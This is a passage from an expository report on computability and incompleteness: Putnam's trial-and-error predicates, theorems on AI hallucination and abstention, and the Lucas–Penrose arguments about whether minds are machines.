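| Print nothing and keep running P | None | For every P that loops |
| Print "loops" at once, keep running P, and change to "halts" if P stops | Temporary ones, for every P that halts | None, but "loops" never becomes final |

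The American philosopher Hilary Putnam studied programs that may revise their answers. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, asked what happens if a decision procedure may "change its mind" any finite number of times. His machine prints a finite sequence of yeses and nos, and only the last one counts. For halting, the guess after t steps is

g(P, x, t) = "halts" if P stops on x within t steps, and "loops" otherwise.

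As t increases, this guess changes at most once, and from some point on it is right. Logicians say that the program computes the answer in the limit. A machine that is allowed to err and then correct itself can therefore settle on the right answer for every P and x, which no halting tester can do.

The diagonal argument still holds, because it concerns final verdicts and the guesser can revise its answers. Suppose D runs the guesser on D's own code and stops as soon as the guesser prints "loops". The guess is wrong at that moment, but the guesser keeps running D, detects that D has stopped, and changes the guess to "halts". If D instead waits for a guarantee that "loops" is final, the guarantee never comes, so D runs forever and "loops" is correct.

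No program can supply such a guarantee in every case. If a program could calculate, from P and x, a number of steps after which the guess never changes, we could run P on x for that many steps, read off the guess and so have Turing's impossible program H. For the same reason, no computable formula gives a long enough waiting time for all programs up to a given length. The guesser is eventually right about every program, and a user can rely on the answer "halts". But if the answer is "loops", she can never rule out error from the guesser's output, even if that answer was right from the start.

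Some questions need more revisions. To find out whether exactly one of two programs halts, a machine can start with "no", change to "yes" when one of them stops, and change back to "no" if the other stops too. *On the arithmetical complexity of models*, a recent paper in logic, restates Putnam's result that procedures with a fixed maximum number of changes can answer exactly the questions built from halting-type questions with "and", "or" and "not". If the number of changes is finite but has no fixed maximum, the procedures can answer exactly the questions that an ordinary program could answer by consulting H, a result the paper credits to the logician Joseph Shoenfield.

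Even a machine that can revise its guesses cannot always settle on the right answer to some questions, such as whether a given program halts on every input. Suppose a machine could do this. We could then write a program Q which, on input n, goes through the machine's guesses about Q itself from the nth onwards and stops when it finds a "no". Standard techniques let a program use its own text in this way. If the guesses settle on "no", Q always finds one, so it halts on every input and "no" is wrong. If they settle on "yes", there are only finitely many "no" guesses, so Q runs forever on every large enough n and "yes" is wrong.

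### The Consistent Reasoning Paradox

Turing argued that a machine must risk error to find new methods. Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, trace the risk to the more ordinary ability to recognise the same question in different words. A person who can work out whether Lisa, at 179 cm, is taller than John, at 178 cm, will normally give the same answer however the question is phrased. Bastounis and colleagues call this consistent reasoning. They argue that an AI that always answers and tries to reason consistently will hallucinate infinitely often, even on problems for which there is another program that never errs.

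Their main example is about dosage. A patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments that deliver a₁ and a₂ per second. The task is to choose the durations x₁ and x₂ that give the shortest total time:

minimise x₁ + x₂, subject to a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ = 1, x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0.

If a₁ = 1/10 and a₂ = 1/2, the dose requirement gives x₂ = 2 − x₁/5. The total time is then 2 + 4x₁/5, which is smallest when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 2. In general, the best plan is to use only the faster treatment. If both rates are 1/2, any split of two seconds between the treatments is correct.

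The difficulty comes from how the questions state the rates. Bastounis and colleagues use Turing's 1936 idea that a program can describe a number. In their version, the program takes a whole number n and prints a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of the number it describes. Many programs describe the same number. For 1/2, one program might print 1/2 every time, while another prints 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. Two dosage questions are equivalent if their programs describe the same two rates. The AI can both run these programs and read their text.

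Let Γ be any AI that answers every question of this form. Bastounis and colleagues use Γ's own code to construct questions on which it fails. A simplified construction shows how, using two programs for the rates. On input n, each program runs Γ for n steps on the very question being constructed.

1. As long as Γ has not answered, both programs print 1/2.
2. Suppose Γ answers at step m and gives the first treatment one second or more. From then on, the second program prints 1/2 + 2⁻ᵐ. The second treatment is therefore slightly faster, and the correct plan gives the first treatment no time at all.
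3. Suppose instead that Γ gives the first treatment less than one second. From then on, the first program prints 1/2 + 2⁻ᵐ, and the correct plan gives the first treatment almost two seconds.

Both cases are legitimate questions, because the fractions printed before step m are within the permitted distance of the final rate. Γ's answer is wrong by roughly a second or more, and under the theorem an error of more than 0.1 is a failure. More time or memory would not prevent the error, because the programs wait for Γ's answer before they fix the rates.

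This failure is part II of the paradox. Part I is the claim that a program can handle the same problems without error if it meets each problem in only one wording. Such a program can calculate both rates more and more accurately until one is clearly larger, and then choose the faster treatment. The calculation never ends if the rates are equal, but each collection of problems in the theorem contains only one problem with several correct answers, here the one with equal rates. If that problem has only one wording, a programmer can store its text and a correct answer in the program. Given any other wording, the program runs for ever without answering. The contrast between the two parts is less mysterious than the word "paradox" suggests, since the successful program depends on this one stored answer.

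Part III concerns checkers, programs that try to determine whether Γ's answer is right. Bastounis and colleagues prove that this is strictly harder than solving the original problem, and that a checker that always gives a verdict will fail infinitely often even if it has access to a correct solution. One correct solution is not enough because a problem can have several. Suppose Γ proposes one second of each treatment, and the checker has been given a correct plan, two seconds of the first treatment. Γ's answer is right if the rates are equal, and wrong if the first is larger by a billionth. However long the checker compares the rates, it cannot confirm that they are equal.

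Randomness does not help either. If a checker that tosses coins gives the right verdict with a probability above 1/2 on every question in some set, then a program without coins can answer them all correctly. It tries possible sequences of tosses until sequences with a total probability above 1/2 have given the same verdict. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that an AI of this kind cannot be "almost sure". But the probability in their theorem comes from the coins, and it has to exceed 1/2 on every question. The theorem allows a checker that is right about 95% of the questions people actually ask and wrong about the rest, which is close to what an engineer usually means when she says she is 95% sure of an answer.

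According to part IV, an AI can give a correct answer that nobody can prove correct from the standard axioms of mathematics. The dosage construction shows why, if the two programs search for a proof instead of running Γ. They print 1/2 until they find a proof that some particular plan is correct for their own rates, and then they change one rate so that the plan is wrong. If they ever found such a proof, one could also prove from the axioms that the plan was wrong, by tracing the finite search, so the axioms would be inconsistent. If the axioms are consistent, then, the search never succeeds and the rates stay equal. Every way of dividing the two seconds is therefore correct, but none can be proved correct from the axioms.

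Part V describes a system that avoids wrong answers. Given a question and a time limit, it returns either a correct answer with a proof or "I don't know" within that limit. For the dosage problem, it can compare increasingly precise approximations of the two rates until they differ by more than the approximation error could explain. If the programs print exactly 1/10 and 1/2, it can answer at n = 3, when each fraction may be off by at most 1/8 and they differ by 4/10. If the rates differ by only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, it may need about a hundred rounds. If they are equal, it responds "I don't know" whatever the time limit.

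Bastounis and colleagues define an "I don't know" function for such a system. Its value is 1 for questions the system can eventually answer and 0 for those on which it always gives up. A program can compute the function in the limit by starting at 0 and changing to 1 if an answer turns up, just as the halting guesser changes from "loops" to "halts". But in the dosage case no program can compute it outright, because that program would then decide whether two rates are equal. There is therefore no general way to determine in advance which questions the system will never answer, so it has to try for a while before giving up.

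### How far the paradox reaches

The theorem comes with a bound on the length of the questions that defeat an AI. If Γ is a program in MATLAB, a language for numerical computing, then for any number N there are N failing questions whose length is at most

length(Γ) + 3300 + log N.

A trillion of the questions that the AI, Γ, is guaranteed to fail are each at most 3,312 characters longer than Γ's own text. For a checker, the bound is the combined length of the AI and the checker plus 4,400 characters. If Γ's text had a trillion characters, the questions it is guaranteed to fail would be about as long as two million books, far longer than anything a person would type. Bastounis and colleagues reply that only the code that handles basic arithmetic counts toward the length, and that this is usually a tiny part of the whole. That may be true of conventional software, but in a neural network the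 same stored numbers contribute to answers on every subject, and it is unclear which part one could separate off.

They also tried dosage questions on ChatGPT-4o, Gemini Advanced and Claude in 2024. The chatbots got one example right and another wrong, and could not tell whether an alternative answer was also correct. The theorem does not predict failure on these questions, which were far shorter than any chatbot's code, so the mistakes may have had other causes.

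The paradox applies to every artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as a human, only if every AGI must accept questions of any length. Bastounis and colleagues argue that it must, because a person with a scrollbar can answer "What is the last integer in the string 00…01?" however long the string is. A machine that refuses long inputs would therefore fail a sufficiently long Turing test, in which an interrogator puts written questions to a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. But the person answers this question by skipping to the end. Scrolling would not help her answer one of the failing dosage questions, because she would have to work out what an enormous program does. The example shows at most that a human-like machine must accept long inputs, not that it must answer every long question correctly.

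If questions have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, and some lookup table answers them all correctly. Infallibility over such a set of questions is therefore logically possible. But a table that is right about every dosage question of up to a billion characters must be nearly a billion characters long or longer, and it may be that nobody knows how to fill it in.

Bastounis and colleagues also assume that a machine must reason consistently to pass the Turing test. By their formal definition, a consistent system that answers one wording of a problem correctly must answer every equivalent wording correctly or respond "I don't know". People recognise simple rewordings, but someone who can solve the dosage problem when it is written with "1/2" may well be unable to solve it when three thousand characters of MATLAB replace the "1/2", and a machine that imitates her would fail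 too. She would probably admit that she did not know, which is also what Bastounis and colleagues recommend for machines. The Turing test therefore gives no reason to build a machine that always answers, and the proof that hallucination is unavoidable applies only to such a machine.

They describe the system in part V as "fallible yet trustworthy" because it cannot answer everything. In this report's terms, it is infallible on the dosage questions but has incomplete coverage. Their slogan that human-like intelligence brings "human-like fallibility" conflates giving wrong answers with giving none. The theorem also does not imply that a machine's failures resemble a person's in kind or number.

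### The cost of abstaining

A system that responds "I don't know" to every question is never wrong, but it is also useless. So it matters how many questions a system can answer without risking an error.

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, starts with systems that are not allowed to abstain. If a class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable, any program that answers each of them "yes" or "no" is wrong at least once, since otherwise it would decide the class. It is also wrong infinitely often, because a programmer could correct a finite number of errors with a list of exceptions. This forced-answer theorem is just the definition of undecidability applied to a question-answering system. Xu and colleagues made a similar claim about language models in 2024.

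Suppose the system can respond "yes", "no" or "I don't know" to sentences of a consistent formal theory T with enough arithmetic to trace the runs of programs, such as Peano arithmetic. T leaves some sentences unsettled, neither proving nor refuting them. Imamura shows that no computable system that always responds can answer "yes" to every sentence that T proves and "no" to every sentence that T refutes, even if it may abstain on all the unsettled ones.

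To prove this, let A be the set of sentences that T proves and B the set that T refutes. Because T is consistent, A and B have no sentence in common. Suppose that a program F always responds, answers "yes" to everything in A, and answers "no" to everything in B. The set S of sentences to which F answers "yes" then contains all of A and nothing from B, so it separates the two sets. Since F always responds, running it shows whether any given sentence is in S, so S is decidable. But the logician Raymond Smullyan proved in 1958 that no decidable set separates the provable sentences of such a theory from the refutable ones, so F cannot exist.

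A program similar to D explains Smullyan's result. Let E be a program that runs F on the sentence "E prints 1". If F answers "yes", E prints 0 and stops. If F answers "no" or "I don't know", E prints 1 and stops. The run is finite in every case, so T can trace it and prove or refute the sentence. If F answered "yes", T refutes the sentence, so F was wrong. If F gave either of the other answers, T proves the sentence. F was therefore wrong if it answered "no", and it left a provable sentence undecided if it answered "I don't know".

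An F that is never wrong must therefore abstain here, and E then prints 1. Anyone can find this answer by running E for slightly longer than F took to respond, and a second system with a little more time can find it too. But the second system has its own E, on which it must also abstain if it is never wrong. Adding the missed answers to a list does not solve the problem, because any F that is never wrong leaves infinitely many settled questions unanswered.

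Dosage questions have the same structure. Let A be the questions in which the first treatment is faster and B those in which the second is. An AI that always gave a correct plan would separate A from B, because it would give the first treatment more than one second for every question in A and less than one second for every question in B. When the rates are equal, it may give the first treatment more or less than one second. This freedom helps explain why Bastounis and colleagues can say that the problems behind their paradox are strictly easier than the halting problem, even though no program solves them all.

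The result applies only to systems that always respond. A program that may run forever can search for a proof and a refutation of a sentence at the same time, and answer as soon as it finds either. It correctly reports everything that T settles, but it never stops on sentences such as Gödel's G. While it runs, a user cannot tell whether the sentence is unsettled or the proof is long. If she adds a time limit, the program always responds, but it abstains on every sentence whose proof or refutation takes longer than that to find. Imamura also shows that programs that may run forever face a similar obstacle with harder pairs of sets. The obstacle does not arise in a decidable theory, such as the arithmetic of addition alone.

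Designers of question-answering systems must choose among four options in undecidable subjects. A system can be wrong on some questions, decline to answer some that have provable answers, keep users waiting indefinitely, or give answers that it may later withdraw. Turing's claim that an infallible machine cannot be intelligent is true only if intelligence excludes the last three options, all of which mathematicians use.

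None of these theorems gives a rate at which a system will err or abstain, and Imamura states that the coverage result does not estimate rates of hallucination in practice. Suppose that every millionth question on a list asks whether some program halts, while all the others ask whether some number is even. The list as a whole is undecidable, yet a system that answers only the questions about even numbers is never wrong and abstains on just one question in a million. If the proportions were reversed, the list would be equally undecidable, but the same system would abstain on all but one question in a million.

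## The view that human mathematicians escape the limit

Gödel believed that the human mind can do more mathematics than any machine, but he did not think his theorems proved it. He explained what he thought they did prove in his 1951 Gibbs Lecture. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose later claimed to have the proof that Gödel lacked. If they are right, the limits that Gödel and Turing discovered apply to machines but not to people.

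### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel concluded that at least one of two claims is true. The first is that the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", even within pure mathematics. The second is that some diophantine problems (questions about the whole-number solutions of equations) are absolutely unsolvable, meaning that no proof a human mind could conceive would settle them, whatever axioms it used.

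According to *On the question of absolute undecidability* (2010), Gödel was quick to point out that the incompleteness theorems give no example of such a problem. Second-order arithmetic, which also has axioms about sets of numbers, proves the consistency sentence that Peano arithmetic cannot prove. Third-order arithmetic does the same for second-order arithmetic, and so on.

The argument concerns an idealised mind with unlimited time and memory. An actual mathematician proves only finitely many theorems, and some program prints exactly that list, so her output cannot be beyond every machine. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, reconstructs Gödel's reasoning about the ideal case. Let K be the set of arithmetical sentences that the idealised mind can prove, and assume that they are all true. Suppose that some machine produces exactly the sentences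 in K, so that they are the theorems of a formal system F. Since they are all true, F is consistent, and by the second incompleteness theorem Cons(F) is a truth that F does not prove. The mind can prove only what F proves, so it cannot prove Cons(F) either. It also cannot refute Cons(F), because it proves only truths. Cons(F), which logicians can rewrite as a diophantine problem, is therefore absolutely unsolvable.

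Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact", which is fair if we assume that the idealised mind never proves a falsehood. He did not think he had established either half of it. He explained in the lecture that the theorems allow for a machine that produces exactly what the mind can prove, as long as people can never know with mathematical certainty that everything it produces is correct. The mind would then be a machine that cannot fully understand its own functioning, and it would mistake this inability for a sign that its powers are inexhaustible.

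According to Koellner, Gödel was convinced that the first claim is true and the second false, so that human reason could in principle settle every mathematical question. Kossak, a mathematician at the City University of New York, writes that Gödel believed both claims. Koellner and Kossak agree that Gödel thought the mind surpasses every machine. Gödel told the logician Hao Wang that a clear proof of this would follow if someone resolved the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth.

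Gödel also thought that each claim counts against materialism. If the mind surpasses every finite machine, he argued, its working does not reduce to that of the brain, which appears to be a finite machine of neurons and connections. If there are absolutely unsolvable problems, mathematics is not merely a human creation, because he thought creators necessarily know all the properties of what they create. The second inference is weak, because a programmer can create a program without knowing whether it halts.

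### Lucas's argument

Lucas, a philosopher at Merton College, Oxford, claimed the first half of the disjunction outright in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), arguing as follows.

1. A machine is a concrete instance of a formal system, and the sentences it can produce as true are the theorems of that system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a sentence G that it cannot produce as true. G says, in effect, that it is unprovable in the machine's system.
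3. A person who follows Gödel's proof can see that G is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that this machine cannot, so the machine is not an adequate model of her mind.
5. The same holds for every consistent machine that can do arithmetic, so minds are not machines.

Lucas reported that almost every mathematical logician he had asked confessed to similar thoughts. Lucas (2003) later recalled writing the paper in the wake of Turing's 1950 article, wanting to show that minds are not Turing machines. Turing's theorem is easier to prove and applies to machines directly, but he used Gödel's because it gave him "something more". His argument needs a sentence that people appear to recognise as true, and G seems to be one.

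The argument fails at step 3. Gödel's proof shows that G is true if F, the machine's system, is consistent. F can prove this conditional too, as part of the proof of the second incompleteness theorem. So the person can establish something that the machine cannot only if she also knows that F is consistent. Lucas made the machine's consistency a condition in step 2, but the machine can meet that condition without the person knowing that it does. Putnam made this objection in 1960 to an earlier version of the argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. Raatikainen lists several other logicians who have found such arguments flawed, including George Boolos, Martin Davis and Solomon Feferman.

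It can be extremely hard to know whether a system is consistent. Koellner's example is PA + R, which is Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis (R) added as an axiom. R is a conjecture about prime numbers, and the Clay Institute has offered a million dollars for settling it. R is equivalent to the statement that a certain program never halts. If R is false, the program halts, and Peano arithmetic can prove that it halts and so refute R, which makes PA + R inconsistent. If R is true, all the axioms are true, so PA + R is consistent. Anyone who knew whether PA + R is consistent would therefore know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true.

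Lucas could reply that the idealised mind knows the answer even if he does not. But the same method turns every question about whether a program runs for ever into a question about whether a system is consistent, so a mind that could judge the consistency of every system could solve the halting problem. No machine can do that, so assuming that people can judge every system's consistency already assumes the conclusion that they surpass machines.

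Lucas's main answer to his critics was that the mechanist must say that her machine is consistent. If she presents it as a model of his mind, she cannot call it inconsistent, because an inconsistent machine would prove every sentence and he does not believe every sentence. He then accepts her statement that it is consistent and infers G. In an interview with the website Simply Charly, he said he wanted to start from the sceptic's position and use arguments that the sceptic could not deny without self-contradiction.

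Lucas's argument works against a mechanist who names a particular machine and claims to know that it is consistent. But she could say only that it is probably consistent, and then Lucas can conclude only that G, the machine's Gödel sentence, is probably true. If she does know that the machine is consistent, Lucas has learned G with her help, and the machine could learn it too if she told it the same thing. She might also deny that a reasoner must either be consistent or believe everything, because people often hold contradictory beliefs without drawing every conclusion from them. Or she might claim only that a person is some machine, without naming it. Benacerraf (1967), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, raised the possibility that a person is a machine but cannot know which one.

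### Turing's petty triumph

In his 1950 article, eleven years before Lucas's paper, Turing discussed this kind of argument as the "mathematical objection" to thinking machines. His theorem supplies a question that a given machine cannot answer correctly. If the machine gives a definite answer, the questioner knows it is wrong and feels superior. Turing granted that the feeling is genuine but thought it unimportant, since people often give wrong answers themselves.

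He added that the questioner has won a "petty triumph" over one machine, not over all machines at once. For any given machine there might be a cleverer person, but there might also be another machine cleverer than that person, and so on. This is a good reply to step 5 of Lucas's argument. A simple program can take the description of any formal system and print that system's Gödel sentence, so it can do for each machine in turn what Lucas does. If the machines are sound, every sentence it prints about them is true. Since this program is itself a machine, Lucas's ability to do the same does not show that he is not one.

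Lucas might say that the program prints G without seeing that G is true. But if seeing means knowing that F is consistent, a person who does not know this is in no better position than the program. If it means having a conscious experience of understanding, Gödel's theorem is not about that.

### Penrose's first argument

Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and defended it at greater length in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound" algorithm to find out what is true. Gödel had drawn the same conclusion in 1951, and Koellner proves it from explicit assumptions about what the idealised mind can do. But this conclusion does not rule out that mathematicians use a sound algorithm that they cannot know to be sound.

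Penrose tried to exclude this in the 1994 book. He argued that if a system F captured mathematicians' reasoning, they could examine F and see that it is sound. They would see that its axioms are true, because F captures what they can see to be true. They would also see that its rules are valid, because their reasoning could not plausibly rely on rules they regard as fundamentally dubious.

Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, objected that F need not resemble a list of axioms and rules. It might be a simulation of a whole brain that processes a statement and outputs "yes" or "no". Logicians can convert any such program into a formal system with the same consequences, but the rules of that system may be about as complicated as the original program. People could then reason by rules they never judged dubious, because they never had a chance to evaluate them.

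Chalmers considered a quicker reply, that human reasoning is unsound and so Gödel's theorem does not apply to it. He did not want to rely on this because it would suggest that people need to be unsound to see that Gödel sentences are true, and that no sound system could match this part of their ability. He found that implausible. He granted that people may be sound underneath, despite their occasional slips. The mechanist can then say that human reasoning is a sound system F and that people cannot tell by introspection which system it is. They might discover by studying brains that F describes them, but this evidence would come from outside F, so they could learn about F's consistency in this way without contradiction.

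### "Suppose I am F"

*Shadows of the Mind* contains a second argument, which most reviewers missed. It does not require anyone to examine F and recognise from this that F is sound. Penrose (1996) restated the argument in a reply to nine commentators. Here "I am F" is short for "F captures every method of mathematical proof that people could in principle use".

1. Suppose that I am F. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
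2. Let F′ be F together with the extra assertion "I am F". On the supposition, that assertion is true, so F′ is sound as well.
3. The Gödel sentence of F′, G(F′), is therefore true, and F′ does not prove it.
4. But I have just worked out that G(F′) is true if I am F. F′ is meant to capture everything I can work out from that supposition, so F′ should prove G(F′).
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other system.

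The argument is cleverer than Lucas's because the reasoner supposes that F is her own reasoning, which she already trusts, so she can conclude that F is sound without inspecting a brain-sized program. In Chalmers's version she supposes that she knows she is F, so the conclusion would be only that nobody can know which system they are. Penrose insisted that the weaker supposition "I am F" is enough, and that people are therefore not identical to any system they could know of, whether or not they believed they were.

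Chalmers found the flaw in the premise that the reasoner knows her own methods are sound. Following a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, a computer scientist, he showed that a reasoner who is certain of her own consistency runs into a contradiction whether or not she is a machine. Suppose she accepts Peano arithmetic, can reason about her own beliefs, and notices what she believes. Write B(A) for "I believe A". A diagonal construction gives a sentence S for which she can prove

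S ↔ not-B(S).

If she believed S, she would believe not-B(S) because of the equivalence. She would also believe B(S), because she notices her own beliefs, so her beliefs would be inconsistent. She can follow this argument herself, so she knows that if her beliefs are consistent, she does not believe S. If she is also certain that they are consistent, she concludes that she does not believe S and infers S from the equivalence. She then believes S, so her beliefs are inconsistent.

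This reasoning does not assume that the reasoner follows a program. Penrose derived a contradiction from two assumptions, that the reasoner is a formal system and that she knows she is sound, and he rejected the first. Chalmers showed that the second leads to a contradiction without the first, so the contradiction is not evidence against the view that the mind is a machine.

McCullough (1995), in *Can Humans Escape Gödel?*, illustrates the problem with a thought experiment. Scientists attach probes to a person's brain that flash a "yes" light or a "no" light according to what he believes about a question, and then ask him, "Will the 'no' light flash?" If he believes it will not, it flashes and he is wrong. If he believes it will, the "yes" light flashes instead and he is also wrong. If he forms no belief, the "no" light stays dark, so the right answer is "no", which everyone in the room except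 him can correctly believe. He could not avoid this limit by thinking harder or by having a mind that no program can imitate.

McCullough also points out that Gödel's theorem applies to some systems whose axioms no machine could list. One such system combines all the truths of arithmetic with the standard axioms of set theory. If this system is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, because it can define which sentences are its theorems. So if Penrose's argument worked, it would rule out every mathematical description of human reasoning, whether computable or not. That would conflict with Penrose's hope that a future physics will explain how the mind does what no computer can do.

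Penrose replied that a reasoner can trust herself without contradiction if she limits what she asserts. He described a system that asserts only true sentences of the form "this computation never halts". The system can still think, without asserting it, that everything it asserts is true. The diagonal sentence S is about belief, not a computation, so the system does not have to assert it, and the contradiction does not arise.

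The example shows that self-trust can be harmless, but it does not make the argument against mechanism work. There, the reasoner must use her self-trust to get from "I am F" to the assertion of G(F′), so truth and provability enter her reasoning even if she never mentions them in her conclusions. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, concludes that the argument seems to require unrestricted concepts of truth and of what people can know. If so, its premises are inconsistent, and the usual ways of restricting these concepts either make the reasoning invalid or assume things a mechanist need not accept.

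In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, Koellner (2018) also finds that Penrose's argument requires a concept of truth that applies to sentences about truth, and a similar concept of provability. Gödel wanted someone to resolve the paradoxes of these self-applicable concepts. Koellner gives a natural system of axioms for them, DTK, which proves Gödel's disjunction but does not vindicate the argument. Other logicians have constructed a theory in which Penrose's strategy works, though it relies on a feature of the theory that they consider pathological.

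### Knowing that one is a machine

In the 1980s, the logician William Reinhardt showed that Benacerraf's suggestion, that people may be machines without knowing which ones, is consistent with very generous assumptions about human reason. His results use a system that Koellner calls EAT, which adds to Peano arithmetic axioms about truth and about what an idealised mind can prove. Under these axioms, the mind knows every logical truth (most of which have more symbols than the observable universe has particles), draws all the consequences of what it knows, proves only truths, and knows that it has these powers.

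In the table, F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on are all the formal systems, one for each machine. "K = Fₑ" means that the mind can prove exactly the arithmetical sentences that Fₑ proves. K in front of a statement means that the mind can prove it.

| Claim | In symbols | Consistent with EAT? |
|---|---|---|
| The mind is some machine | ∃e (K = Fₑ) | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| The mind can prove that it is some machine | K ∃e (K = Fₑ) | Yes (Carlson) |
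| There is a particular machine that the mind can prove it is | ∃e K (K = Fₑ) | No (Reinhardt) |

The third claim fails for the reason Gödel gave. If the mind could prove that it is system 17, it could use its knowledge that it proves only truths to prove that system 17 is sound and therefore consistent. But system 17 does not prove its own consistency, so the mind would not be system 17.

The second claim avoids this problem. Reinhardt conjectured that the claim is consistent with EAT, and Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000. A mind that knows only that it is one of the systems can conclude that this system is consistent. But it cannot derive the consistency sentence of any particular system from this, because each system has a different one and the mind does not know which system it is. Similarly, someone can know that her safe has a combination without knowing what the combination is.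 Koellner suggests that Lucas and Penrose may have confused the second and third lines of the table, which differ only in the order of "K" and "∃e".

EAT assumes that the mind knows it proves only truths. The same kind of assumption led to a contradiction in Chalmers's argument, but it does not in EAT, because EAT treats "the mind can prove that" as a logical operator, like "not", and its language cannot form the self-referring sentence S. If provability is instead a property of coded sentences, assumptions like these are inconsistent. So EAT assumes more than Lucas and Penrose could consistently claim in a richer language, and their conclusion still does not follow.

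These results show that no valid argument from the axioms of EAT can prove that the mind is not a machine, though they do not show that it is one. Koellner says that the axioms seem to cover everything Lucas and the early Penrose assumed, but he does not claim that they do, because neither writer stated all his assumptions. Someone with a further premise about human reason could still try to prove the first half of Gödel's disjunction.

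### When experts misjudge consistency

Nobody has written down a system that describes a mathematician's reasoning, so nobody has been able to judge whether such a system is consistent. But logicians have often designed much simpler systems that they thought were consistent, and some of these were inconsistent.

The best-known case is the German logician Gottlob Frege. In the first volume of his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), he set out to derive arithmetic from logic, using an axiom which implies that every condition determines the set of things that meet it. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. By its own definition, this set is a member of itself if and only if it is not, so Frege's axiom leads to a contradiction. Frege's second volume was already at the printer's, and he added an appendix with a repair, but the repair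 also failed.

Alonzo Church published a new foundation for logic in 1932 and revised it the next year. In 1935 his students Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser derived a contradiction from it. The part that survived, the lambda calculus, gave Church his definition of computability. In 1942 Rosser also found a contradiction in the system that the American philosopher W. V. Quine had presented in *Mathematical Logic* (1940), and Wang later repaired the system. In 1971 the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf proposed a theory of types that included a type of all types, and the French logician Jean-Yves Girard soon proved it inconsistent.

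We cannot work out an error rate from four notorious failures without also knowing how many systems experts have judged correctly. Peano arithmetic and standard set theory have been in use for about a century or more, and nobody has found a contradiction in either. The failures also support Penrose's view in one respect, since mathematicians found the mistakes and agreed that they were mistakes, but they did so only after experts had trusted the systems. Frege was confident in his system in 1893 and did not see that it was inconsistent, though it has only a handful of axioms. A system that described a whole mathematician would be far larger. Lucas's argument against mechanism requires people to know that such a system is consistent, and the record gives no reason to think that they could.

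McCullough describes how even a cautious reasoner, who adopts no bold new axioms, could end up with such a contradiction. A mathematician starts with Peano arithmetic, whose axioms she finds obvious. She adds its Gödel sentence, then the Gödel sentence of the enlarged system, and so on. She notices that she is following a routine, combines all the systems it produces into one, and adds the Gödel sentence of that system too. Each step looks as safe as the last. But if she ever formalises all of her reasoning, including her habit of trusting whatever she has formalised, the resulting system can prove its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent. If she always stops short of this, there is some part of her reasoning that she has not vouched for.

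### What remains possible

People may still surpass machines for reasons unrelated to Gödel's theorems. Penrose thinks the brain uses physical processes that no computer can simulate. The failure of his logical arguments does not rule this out, but it removes his main reason for believing it. A related idea is that consciousness requires an ability beyond computation. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, include it among 14 objections to the possibility of conscious digital machines, without taking a side.

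People may also be machines. If they are, and their idealised reasoning is sound, Gödel's disjunction implies that there are arithmetical truths no human being could ever prove. But the failure of Lucas's and Penrose's arguments shows only that Gödel's theorems give no reason to exempt people from the limits on machines, not that people are machines.

If Lucas's argument had succeeded, it would have shown that for each machine there is at least one truth that the machine cannot prove and a person can. It would not have shown that anyone is infallible, because a mathematician could have that advantage over every machine and still make more arithmetic mistakes than a pocket calculator.

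## The view that the theorems leave certainty untouched

Lucas and Penrose thought Gödel's theorems revealed something remarkable about the human mind, but many logicians think people read far too much into them. In *Gödel's Theorem: An Incomplete Guide to Its Use and Abuse*, a book for general readers, the Swedish logician Torkel Franzén (2005) remarks that probably no other mathematical theorem has aroused as much interest among non-mathematicians. On his website, *Gödel on the net*, he answers people who invoked the theorem in internet discussion groups, including ones about religion and hip-hop. The American logician Feferman (2006) complains in *The nature and significance of Gödel's incompleteness theorems* that postmodernists cite the theorem as proof that nobody can know anything for sure.

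Franzén and Feferman reply that the theorems are about which sentences particular formal systems prove, and don't give anyone a reason to doubt a proof they already have.

### Unprovable in which system?

The first theorem concerns mathematical truths that are unprovable in a particular system, but a popular summary calls them simply "unprovable". A sentence that one system leaves unsettled may be provable in another, just as every library may lack some book that another library has.

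Proving the sentence in another system is reassuring only if there are independent reasons to believe that system's axioms, because the sentence may simply be one of them. There are such reasons in the case of the consistency of Peano arithmetic (PA). *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (Chow 2018) describes a proof in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. A mathematician constructs the set of whole numbers, checks that PA's axioms are true of it, and concludes that PA is consistent. This proof meets the usual standards of mathematics, but it assumes that every statement in the language of arithmetic is either true or false of the whole numbers, and some people who worry about PA doubt that assumption.

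It is harder to find an independent argument for the consistency of ZFC. On his web page *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem*, Franzén discusses the common argument that nobody can know ZFC is consistent because ZFC does not prove its own consistency. This argument requires that people can know an arithmetical truth only if ZFC proves it, and he sees no obvious reason to accept that. But he concedes that most mathematicians will probably never regard any argument for ZFC's consistency as definitive, because ZFC already covers all the reasoning they have so far found unproblematic. This concession matters because moving to another system helps only if there is another system that people trust.

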